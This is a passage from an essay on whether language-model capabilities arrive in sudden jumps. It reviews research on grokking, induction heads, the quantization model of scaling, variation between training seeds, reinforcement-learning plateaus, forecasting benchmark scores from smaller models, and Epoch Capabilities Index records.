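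MMLU is the main example of a broad jump in the 2022 results, because its average covers 57 subjects. Wei and colleagues thought it striking that knowledge across so many topics might require passing one threshold. But their list includes only 26 of the subjects for Gopher and 30 for Chinchilla, and the models on either side of the jump differed in compute by a factor of 30 to 50. A cruder model with a quarter of the larger model's compute could already have shown much of the improvement.

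Du and colleagues' common threshold is more worrying, because exam questions and maths problems, each in two languages, all began to improve at about the same loss. The multiple-choice format can't fully explain this, because their reading comprehension test uses a similar format and improved smoothly from the start. The researchers suggest that the four tasks are simply harder. Two of the four are close counterparts of the other two, so only two kinds of task share the threshold, and both improved gradually after it.

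Skills that help with many tasks are a more plausible route to a broad jump. Wei and colleagues report that asking LaMDA to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only for models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse, and helped only at around 100 billion. Berti and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks and found almost no emergent abilities when the prompt contained no worked examples. If that is right, many apparently separate jumps all happened because larger models had become able to learn from examples in the prompt.

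These thresholds can move, however. Soon after the first instruction-following results, other researchers got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. A developer that knows about a useful general skill can try to train it into a smaller model, and usually has a commercial reason to, so the risk of a sudden jump is greater with a skill that nobody has thought to look for.

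A job can also work like an exact-match test, which is another reason for caution. In the example with 1,000 tasks, suppose each job consists of 20 of them, picked at random. The larger model can do every job. The cruder one can do 85% of the tasks, but it can do all 20 in only about 4% of jobs. An employer who wanted to replace people entirely would find the cruder model almost worthless and its successor very valuable. But if people can do the three or so missing tasks in a typical job themselves, the cruder model already saves them most of the work.

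## Why networks learn some skills abruptly

How many skills a cruder model lacks depends partly on how networks acquire skills. Researchers have watched small networks go from useless to almost perfect at a task within a short stretch of training, and they can partly explain why. These jumps happen during a training run, so they cast doubt on the second premise only if they also occur between one finished model and the next.

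### Sudden learning during a run

A striking case is a tiny network that learned a kind of clock arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to divide modulo 97, a system in which the numbers start again at zero after 96. They gave it half of the possible equations and wrote each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols didn't show that 5 comes after 4. Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all of the training equations right. On the equations it hadn't seen, it did little better than guessing until about 100,000 steps, and it became nearly perfect only after close to a million. The researchers called this late improvement grokking.

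Grokking depends heavily on how the network is trained. Power and colleagues typically saw it when the training set was barely large enough for the network to learn the rule. With more data, accuracy on unseen equations lagged less behind accuracy on seen ones. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Pretraining a language model on a huge collection of text differs greatly from the conditions that produced the original result. Grokking seems more likely when a developer trains a model repeatedly on a small set of specialised problems.

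Ordinary language models go through a different sudden change. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which brings information from some of the earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. If a story has mentioned "Ottoline Varga" and "Ottoline" comes up again, an induction head finds what followed it last time and makes "Varga" more probable. This helps with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without changing its parameters.

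Induction heads formed within a short window of training, and in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. The window didn't match any scheduled change in the training settings, and some of the small models went through the same change on different data. Afterwards, the models were worse at predicting the next token when a repeated word was followed by a different token than before. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reproduced the change in a small transformer, whose accuracy on an artificial task reached 99.99% as the heads formed. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time a simplified transformer takes to form an induction head grows with the square of the input length.

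A skill like this needs at least two parts. One head has to keep track of which token came before each token, and another has to use that record to find the right one to copy. Each part is of little use without the other, so training barely strengthens either at first. To see what this does to the learning curve, let *a* and *b* be the strengths of the two parts and *u* = *ab* the strength of the whole skill. If training steadily reduces the squared error (1 − *u*)²/2, it changes *a* in proportion to *b*, and *b* in proportion to *a*. When the two start out equal,

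$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(1-u).$$

The skill grows slowly while *u* is small, then fast, then slowly again as *u* approaches 1. If *u* starts at one millionth, reaching 0.1 takes nearly three quarters of the time needed to reach 0.9. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified models of training, describes work by Nam and colleagues that uses such S-shaped curves to explain sudden learning.

### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

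If networks learn skills abruptly, the smoothness of the loss needs explaining. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which a network either has or lacks. Some pieces are useful far more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. The model also assumes that the frequency with which text calls for the *k*th piece follows a power law:

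$$p_k \propto \frac{1}{k^{\alpha+1}}.$$

A network that has learned the first *n* pieces still does badly wherever the text calls for a later one. If lacking a piece always costs the same, the reducible loss is proportional to the total frequency of the missing pieces,

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^{\alpha+1}} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha\, n^{\alpha}}.$$

If every piece also takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times larger has room for ten times as many pieces, and loss follows a power law in size with exponent α.

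In a numerical example with α = 0.5, each token requires exactly one skill, and lacking it adds 2 nats to the token's loss.

| Skills learned | Reducible loss (nats) | Drop from learning one more skill | Drop as a share of the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.021 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.00075 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.000024 | 0.05% |

By the thousandth skill, learning one more barely changes the average loss. Under the corrected formula for loss, a model with a quarter of the compute should have about half the parameters. If the larger model has 1,000 skills, the cruder one has about 500, and the 500 it lacks matter for only about 1% of the text. But the skills are ranked by how often they help to predict text, which needn't match what anyone would pay for them. The cruder model would be nearly worthless only if most of the economic value lay in that 1%.

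Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check that the mechanism works. It has 500 subtasks, and in each one the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits is odd or even. Some subtasks come up much more often than others. Small networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

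The evidence from language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for models from Pythia, a set of open language models with up to several billion parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on many skills at once. If so, a useful cruder model is more likely to come first, because performance on such tokens improves gradually. But this explanation also makes the theory hard to refute, because you can describe almost any gradual curve as the sum of enough small jumps.

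The theory predicts that if a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the exponent for data should be α/(α + 1), where α is the exponent for size. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected exponent for size, 0.348, implies 0.258 for data, but their fitted value is 0.366. The uncorrected exponent for data, 0.285, was much closer to the prediction. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the theory usually gives too low an exponent for training steps. So the theory shows that loss can fall smoothly even when a network learns skills abruptly, but at least some of its details are probably wrong.

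### Two models of the same size

Researchers usually train one model at each size, so when a skill appears abruptly at some size, it is hard to tell whether the model crossed a threshold or got lucky. A random seed determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to see how much the seed matters. In one experiment, they trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

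As networks grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size, so someone who trained one network per size would probably have seen a sudden new ability. Networks also needed a minimum size to succeed. Those with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and very successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. But that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Runs still split into successes and failures when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the split.

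Because retraining a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their last layers at random, and trained each again 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions from MMLU. When 10% of the mixture was exam questions, some of the smaller model's runs scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored 25% or more, the level of guessing. All the larger model's runs scored around that level or better. These runs had to relearn something the original model already knew, so they are only a rough stand-in for training from scratch. The low-scoring and high-scoring runs also differed mostly in their ability to follow an answer format, which is not a transformative skill.

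In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models that others had trained from scratch. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. The team tested saved checkpoints on four tasks to find when each model first gave the right answer. The tasks were copying a string, completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

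All ten models learned the copying task at 160 million parameters and at 410 million, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely among models of the same size. The probability of the right answer typically rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, which are mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 attention heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model had lacked little besides the right attention patterns.

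A small model may finish training before it finds the right pattern, while a larger model finds it before training ends. A jump within a training run can therefore become a jump between finished models. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence covers only elementary tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters.

This variation between runs matters for Christiano's reply because one cruder model may lack an ability that another of the same size has. Suppose 30% of runs at the cruder size learn some ability, and 95% do at the larger size. A company that trains one model of each size will most likely find the ability only in the larger one. If five companies each train a cruder model and the outcomes are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one of those models has the ability. A field with several developers is therefore less likely to be surprised than any one of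 them, though shared data and methods would make the outcomes less independent.

### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could produce sharper jumps than pretraining. In pretraining, every token gives the network a right answer to learn from. In reinforcement learning with all-or-nothing scores, a model that never solves a problem can't learn from the scores which attempts came closer. A model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 tries.

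In a very simple version, one adjustable number *s* sets the probability of success, *q* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>), and training raises *s* in proportion to how much this would improve the average score. It follows that

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = q^2(1-q)^2.$$

While the success rate *q* is small, doubling it makes learning four times as fast. If a model starts at one success in 10,000 tries, its success rate stays below 1% for about 99% of the time it takes to reach 90%. A model that starts at one in 1,000 reaches 90% in about a tenth of the time.

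Suppose a developer gives two models equal amounts of reinforcement learning, half of what the weaker one would need to reach a 90% success rate on a task. The weaker model's success rate rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 5,000, while the stronger model's rises from one in 1,000 to close to 100%. Both models were nearly useless at the task before this training, so even if pretraining improves models smoothly, a cruder model could still perform far worse than its successor after reinforcement learning.

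Developers can work around this problem by starting with easier tasks, giving credit for partial solutions, showing the model some worked answers first, or training for longer. The calculation shows how a jump could happen, but not how often jumps do happen. The results from Michaud, Zhao, Baherwani and their colleagues don't show that either, because they all studied networks that learned from text or answers supplied to them.

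### What would make many skills arrive together

Luck mostly averages out when skills are independent. If models of some size have an 80% chance of learning each of 1,000 skills, nearly every model will learn between 760 and 840 of them. If the 80% chance applies instead to one prerequisite for all the skills, one model in five will learn none of them.

Induction heads are the best-understood candidate for such a prerequisite, because many tasks involve picking up a pattern from the prompt, and a model without these heads would probably be worse at them. But Baherwani and colleagues found that the ability to complete a repeated word appeared rather early in training, even in their smaller models. Every frontier model must have passed this point long ago, so it can't cause a sudden jump in capability in the next one.

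The ability to answer in multiple-choice format is a more mundane shared prerequisite. A model that lacks it fails in every MMLU subject, however much history or chemistry it has learned. Zhao and colleagues think that learning the format drives the sudden gains on the test. If that explains even part of the broad jump in the 2022 results, the cruder models had learned more than their scores reflected.

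Skills that use the same parts of a network don't necessarily emerge at the same time. When Baherwani and colleagues gave their 410-million-parameter models several different strings to copy, the attention heads that mattered for one string overlapped with those for another nearly five times as much as chance would predict. Yet the models learned to copy different strings at different points in training. The researchers speculate that a network learns how to copy separately from when to copy. If a model can learn even two examples of the same simple task at different times, shared parts seem unlikely to make it learn coding, chemistry and persuasion all at once.

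None of these experiments shows a shared prerequisite unlocking many valuable skills in a large model. The closest result is the common threshold that Du and colleagues found, but they didn't trace it to any mechanism that the tasks share.

A prerequisite that current designs can barely learn would be more dangerous, because a new design might suddenly supply it. Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers on a puzzle in which each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. The models learned short rows fairly easily, but none made any progress on rows of 512 cells in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, the models started improving after about 100 steps. An alternative design called MLP-Mixer learned a different puzzle about ten times faster than a transformer, though it did worse on the row puzzle.

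If a bottleneck like this held back many valuable skills, a design that removed it could improve all of them in the same run. Small trials with only short inputs might not show the benefit, since the transformer already does well on the puzzle with short rows.

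## Forecasting a large model's abilities from smaller ones

Before paying for a large model, a developer can test smaller ones built from the same recipe and extrapolate their scores. If these forecasts work, cruder models contain usable information about their successors. That doesn't quite establish the second premise of Christiano's reply, because a developer could correctly forecast that its next model will be far better than its last one. The jump would then surprise only people outside the company. A failed forecast doesn't show that there was a jump either, since scores can also be unpredictable when they are noisy or get worse as models grow.

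### From compute to a test score

The two-step method goes by way of the loss. The developer fits one curve that predicts loss from compute and another that predicts the test score from loss, then chains them together. For the second step, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, use

$$\text{Err}(L) = \varepsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}.$$

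Err is the share of questions that a model with loss *L* gets wrong. A very bad model has an error rate of ε, and *k* and γ set how far and how fast the error rate falls as the loss improves.

This approach makes sense because models with the same loss tend to get the same scores, as Du and colleagues found. But a small error in the loss forecast can cause a large error in the predicted score. Suppose a score rises along an S-shaped curve from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in compute, which lowered the loss by only 0.12 nats in the earlier worked example. If the new model's true score is 50%, a loss forecast that is off by 0.2%, like Marin's, leads to a predicted score between 46% and 54%. A 4% error, which Choshen and colleagues considered about as good as anyone should expect, could lead to a prediction as low as 5% or as high as 95%.

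The direct method skips the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, relate a test score *Q* to training compute *C* by

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where *A* and α are constants for each test. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the scores so that guessing counts as zero. The formula has the same shape as the exact-match formula for sums, with compute in place of model size. If one model scores 10% and another with four times the compute scores 20%, the formula predicts 32% after the next fourfold increase and 46% after the one after that.

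According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by extrapolating a power law fitted to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest of those models used about a fourteenth of GPT-3's compute. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate. The logarithm is undefined for any problem that a model never solves, so the measure suits problems that the small models can already solve occasionally. OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale even when the average improved smoothly.

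### Averages and single tests

Gadre and colleagues report their forecasting errors in much more detail. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. They used the two-step method to forecast the error rates of the largest models from a few small ones that together took a twentieth as much compute to train. The table shows how far off each forecast was, as a percentage of the actual error rate.

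| Test | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 29% | 5% | 26% |
| LAMBADA | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| OpenBookQA | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| HellaSwag | 80% | 26% | 82% |
| Average score on a set of 17 tests | 0.1% | 0.05% | 2.9% |

If a model gets 30% of questions wrong, a forecast that is off by 80% would put its error rate at 54% or 6%. Such a forecast is nearly useless, but the average over 17 tests was almost exactly right.

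Averages are easier to forecast because independent deviations from trend partly cancel out. If each of 17 scores typically strays 10 points from its trend, and they stray independently, their average typically strays by only 2.4 points. A broad jump wouldn't cancel out, because it would move most scores in the same direction. The accurate averages are therefore evidence against broad jumps among models of this size. The evidence is mild, because Gadre and colleagues chose tests on which a model with 154 million parameters could already beat chance by at least 10 points, which excludes the emergent abilities people worry about most.

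Forecasting test scores also required a less crude model than forecasting loss did. When Gadre and colleagues left a 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second step for the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama, the error in the predicted average score rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. The omitted model used about a 24th of the large one's compute, and the next largest in the fit used only about a 280th. They forecast loss to within 0.7% using 300 times less compute. A developer that trains only tiny models first may therefore be able to predict its next model's loss quite precisely but not its test scores.

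Krajewski and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, report much smaller errors on single tests. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, which they tested on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the direct formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.5 points on science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In a comparison of methods, the direct formula was off by an average of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. The researchers attribute the two-step method's larger misses to errors that accumulate from one step to the next.

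The second step is inaccurate even with a perfect loss forecast, so accumulated errors are only part of the problem. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used S-shaped curves to predict scores from each model's true future loss, and the predictions were still off by 3.6 points on average over 66 tests. The team then trained a small neural network to forecast scores from the scores so far and the probabilities the model gave to individual tokens. Its forecasts were off by 2.0 points. Part of its advantage came from using those separate probabilities, which can't be recovered from an average loss.

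Hu and colleagues forecast the last 80% of a training run from its first 20%, so their figures measure how well checkpoints predict a finished model, not how well a cruder model predicts its successor. They also tested the forecasts on models from other developers, with different data and designs. Forecasts from the S-shaped curves were about four times worse on those models than on a repeat of a familiar run with a new random seed.

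### Why the studies disagree

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined all 46 tests in Gadre's collection, including those Gadre and colleagues left out of their average. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising steeply. These results seem hard to reconcile with the Apple team's errors of about two points.

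Much of the difference comes from which tests and models the researchers included. The Apple team chose popular benchmarks and fitted its formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. Lourie and colleagues included tests that may have been too hard for every model in the collection. The range of models matters too. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a group with a wider range of losses did.

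The two teams also had different standards for success. Lourie and colleagues called a test predictable if its scores closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They put curves with a flat stretch followed by a steep rise in a separate category, called breakthrough scaling, because such curves are hard to extrapolate. The Apple formula is S-shaped, so it can fit some of these curves, but only if the data include part of the rise. Krajewski and colleagues say that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from test to test.

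Only one of the irregular patterns that Lourie and colleagues found, breakthrough scaling, resembles the jump that would contradict the second premise. A score that fluctuates or declines makes planning harder, but it gives little reason to expect the next model to be suddenly much more capable. The 39% figure is therefore a good reason to be cautious about forecasts, but much weaker evidence of sudden jumps.

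Training data can determine whether scores improve with scale. The Apple team's main mixture was 15% code and 10% maths. When the researchers trained models on C4, which is general web text, scores on coding and maths tests stayed at chance. If they had added code and maths only to the last and largest run, its scores would probably have leapt, mostly because of the data, and a forecast from the smaller models would have missed the leap. The format of a test can also affect the curve. On CommonsenseQA, one project's scores rose and fell as models improved, while another's followed a clean curve. The two projects had trained on some of the same text, but one gave the models fewer answers to choose from.

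Poorly tuned small models may also cause false jumps. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of larger ones. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

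Larger models were easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. A developer that puts equally little effort into tuning each size will therefore tend to underrate its smallest models the most, and the next larger model will look like a bigger advance than it is.

Long-range forecasts are unreliable even with careful tuning. The researchers fitted the law to several different samples of 128 runs at four small sizes. The fits agreed near the data but diverged widely at much larger scales. *Small-Scale Experiments* therefore recommends using small models mainly to compare designs, and checking the comparison at a somewhat larger size. The paper also relies on the link between loss and ability, which holds only while the training data stay the same, so a developer that changes its data between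 generations can't assume that a given loss still goes with the same abilities.

Methods also improve over time, so a curve fitted to old models can become too pessimistic. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results from about 5,000 existing models, and evaluated about 2,000 more, on six benchmarks. Most of these models were post-trained. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below, as a measure of what the best current methods can achieve. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

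On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the expected 98%. In maths, newer models exceeded the old boundary more often than expected, because developers kept finding ways to get more from the same compute. This test holds compute roughly fixed, so it doesn't measure how well the boundary extends to larger models.

Zhang and colleagues also found that before post-training, models often scored worse than others trained with less compute, whereas the boundary after post-training rose much more consistently as compute increased. Pretrained models were well below what post-training could achieve in maths and in following instructions. A developer that tests a cruder model before post-training may therefore see little of what it could do and also underestimate its successor.

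### When the small models score almost nothing

The hardest abilities to forecast are those that small models barely have. Suppose a model gets 5 questions out of 1,000 right, and one with four times the compute gets 20. The Apple formula predicts that a model with 64 times the first one's compute will score 12%. If the first model had got 10 right instead of 5, which could easily happen by luck, the prediction would be 6%. If both models get none right, the developer can't fit a curve.

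Researchers have tried several ways around this. Bhagia and colleagues (2024) trained small "ladders" of models and measured the probability each gave to the correct answer, which can change even when the score doesn't. According to Krajewski and colleagues, this produced good fits on multiple-choice tests, but it isn't obvious how to apply it to tasks such as writing code, which can have many correct answers. Snell and colleagues (2024) gave models extra training on different amounts of data from the task itself, which can bring out an ability small models don't yet show. They then fitted a curve to the amount of extra data to predict scores on the original task.

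*Hinted Scaling Laws* by van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) makes the test easier instead. A model sees part of a worked solution, such as its opening or a random selection of its words, and then has to answer the question. The researchers vary the size of the hint and fit one surface to all the results. In its simplest form, the surface is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 c + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}},$$

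where *c* is the logarithm of training compute to base ten and *H* is the size of the hint. Under this formula, increasing *H* by one has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10 to the power β₂/β₁. To forecast a larger model's score on the real test, you put in its compute and set *H* to zero.

The team tried this on GSM8K with Marin's Delphi models. Without hints, every model below 10²² FLOP solved about 2% of the problems or fewer. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%, so the researchers could use scores from even very small models in their fit. The largest Delphi model, at 10²³ FLOP, scored 25.9% without hints. An ordinary S-curve predicted about 14%, even when the fit included models with a tenth of that model's compute. The best forecast using hints came within three percentage points of the actual score, using only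 models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute.

This result is encouraging for forecasters, but it also shows that a cruder model's usual score can be a poor guide to a larger model's ability. Someone who looked only at unhinted scores would have expected the large model to be about half as good as it was. The small models did contain information about the large model's ability, but only a special test revealed it.

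The most accurate forecasts used a stronger model as a teacher. At each token, van Adrichem and colleagues combined the teacher's predictions with those of the model they were testing, giving the teacher more weight when the hint was larger. The teacher was an existing Llama model that was given the full solution. The forecasts were poor when the teacher instead came from the same family as the models being forecast. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to use as a teacher, so it may have to rely on the cruder kinds of hint. On the Delphi models, one of those gave forecasts that were much too low and the other much too high when forecasting more than tenfold ahead, although averaging the two worked fairly well.

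Random variation between training runs also affects these forecasts. The teacher method was off by 3.3 points on average when it used several runs at most of the smaller sizes, and by 10.2 when it used only the original run at each size. Repeating small runs is cheap, but few developers will want to repeat a run several times if it costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Every version of this method needs questions with known solutions. A developer can use it to forecast when models will master a particular kind of maths problem or, in principle, a particular dangerous skill, but not to forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

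### How far ahead the forecasts reach

In Christiano's funding argument, the cruder model has about a quarter of its successor's effective compute, and most of these forecasts span a larger gap. The Apple team's longest forecast covers a 6.7-fold increase in compute, which is 1.2 years of growth at the recent pace of five times a year. Gadre's twentyfold increase equals 1.9 years of growth, and the thousandfold increases in the GPT-4 and Delphi forecasts equal 4.3 years. A developer that already has a model with a quarter of the compute, built from the same recipe, should be able to forecast the larger model's average score to within a few percent. For a single test that the smaller model can already partly do, the forecast should typically be within a few points, with an occasional large error.

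Apart from GPT-4, though, these are small models. The largest Delphi run used about 1/5,000 of the compute Epoch estimates for Grok 4. The tests are mostly short questions and small programs. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest applying hints to long tasks by replaying the start of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, but they haven't tried it. Because small gains in reliability matter most on long tasks, accurate forecasts of exam scores may be a poor guide to when a model becomes worth paying for.

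### Forecasts for reinforcement learning

The main attempt to forecast the results of reinforcement learning is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) on their experiments. They describe the share of problems that a model solves after an amount *C* of reinforcement learning compute by

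$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

The model starts at *R*₀ and approaches a ceiling, *A*. It has made half of the total gain when compute reaches *C*<sub>mid</sub>, and *B* sets how steep the rise is. Going from a tenth of the gain to nine tenths takes 81<sup>1/*B*</sup> times as much compute, which is 81 times if *B* is 1 and nine times if *B* is 2.

Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the next 50,000. They also fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and predicted its progress up to 45,000. Both predictions closely matched the models' results on maths problems that weren't in the training data.

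A forecast from much earlier in a run would be far less certain, because the start of the curve contains little information about the ceiling. For example, two runs could both have *B* equal to 1, but one can gain at most 20 points and is halfway there after 19 units of compute, while the other can gain 40 and is halfway after 39. Both gain 1.0 point in the first unit, and after two units they have gained 1.9 and 2.0, a difference too small for any realistic test to detect. After 100 units, the first has gained 17 points and the second 29.

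Ceilings also depend on technical details. Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% just by using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer. They also found that some methods that look better with little compute turn out worse with a lot, so a developer that compares methods using short runs can pick the wrong one.

Later work has found similar limits on such forecasts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds them highly reliable at up to twice the compute for maths and for average scores, but less consistent for coding and planning. It also reports that the ceiling usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most runs have available. Several teams therefore fit a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute. This line and the curve with a ceiling both fit the observed part of a run extremely well, but their forecasts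 must eventually diverge because the line has no ceiling.

All these curves describe one fixed model during training. To forecast its successor, a developer would also need to know how the starting point, the ceiling and the speed of learning change with model size. They can change a lot. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Companies have also been taking much larger steps than any forecast in these experiments. Khatri and colleagues say that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

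## How large the jumps in frontier models have been

OpenAI used about 300 times as much training compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and developers have since increased their reinforcement learning tenfold from one model to the next. If steps of that size could cause enormous jumps in capability, released models should show some sign of it. There have been jumps, but on the broadest measure available, the largest well-measured jump put the field between one and two years ahead of its earlier trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires.

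### One scale for many tests

Single tests are poor measures of long-run progress because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines 41 of them into one score per model. It works much like the statistics behind standardised exams. Each model has an ability *C*, and each test *b* has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*. The expected score is

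$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_b\,(C - D_b)}}.$$

Epoch estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty and steepness together, using models that have taken overlapping sets of tests. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.3. A model with an ability of 144 scores 14% on it, and one with an ability of 150 scores 50%. If the steepness were 0.1, the same six-point gain would raise the score only from 35% to 50%. The same gain in general ability can therefore look abrupt on one test and gradual on another.

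Epoch AI sets the scale of its index arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says that a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

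The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine how its scores are spaced, so equal gains in points may not be equal gains in ability. Converting points into years of progress removes the arbitrary unit but doesn't correct any uneven spacing.

### The record holders

Epoch AI lists every model that had the highest score when it came out, using data from 1 September 2026.

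| Model | Released | Score | Gain on the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
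| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

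Two gains stand out, both from OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on the same day, and o1-preview scored 135.8, slightly less than o1-mini. At roughly the recent pace of 15 points a year, a six-point gain equals about five months of progress. But progress had been slower before these models, and AI Impacts measures a jump against the earlier rate.

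That earlier rate depends on which models you include. Epoch AI's September analysis gives 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for the record holders since. An earlier Epoch analysis estimated that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. The size of the discontinuity is the gain divided by the old rate, minus the time since the last record.

| Step | Months ahead at 6 points a year | At 8 | At 14 |
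|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini | 10.5 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| o1-mini to o1 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
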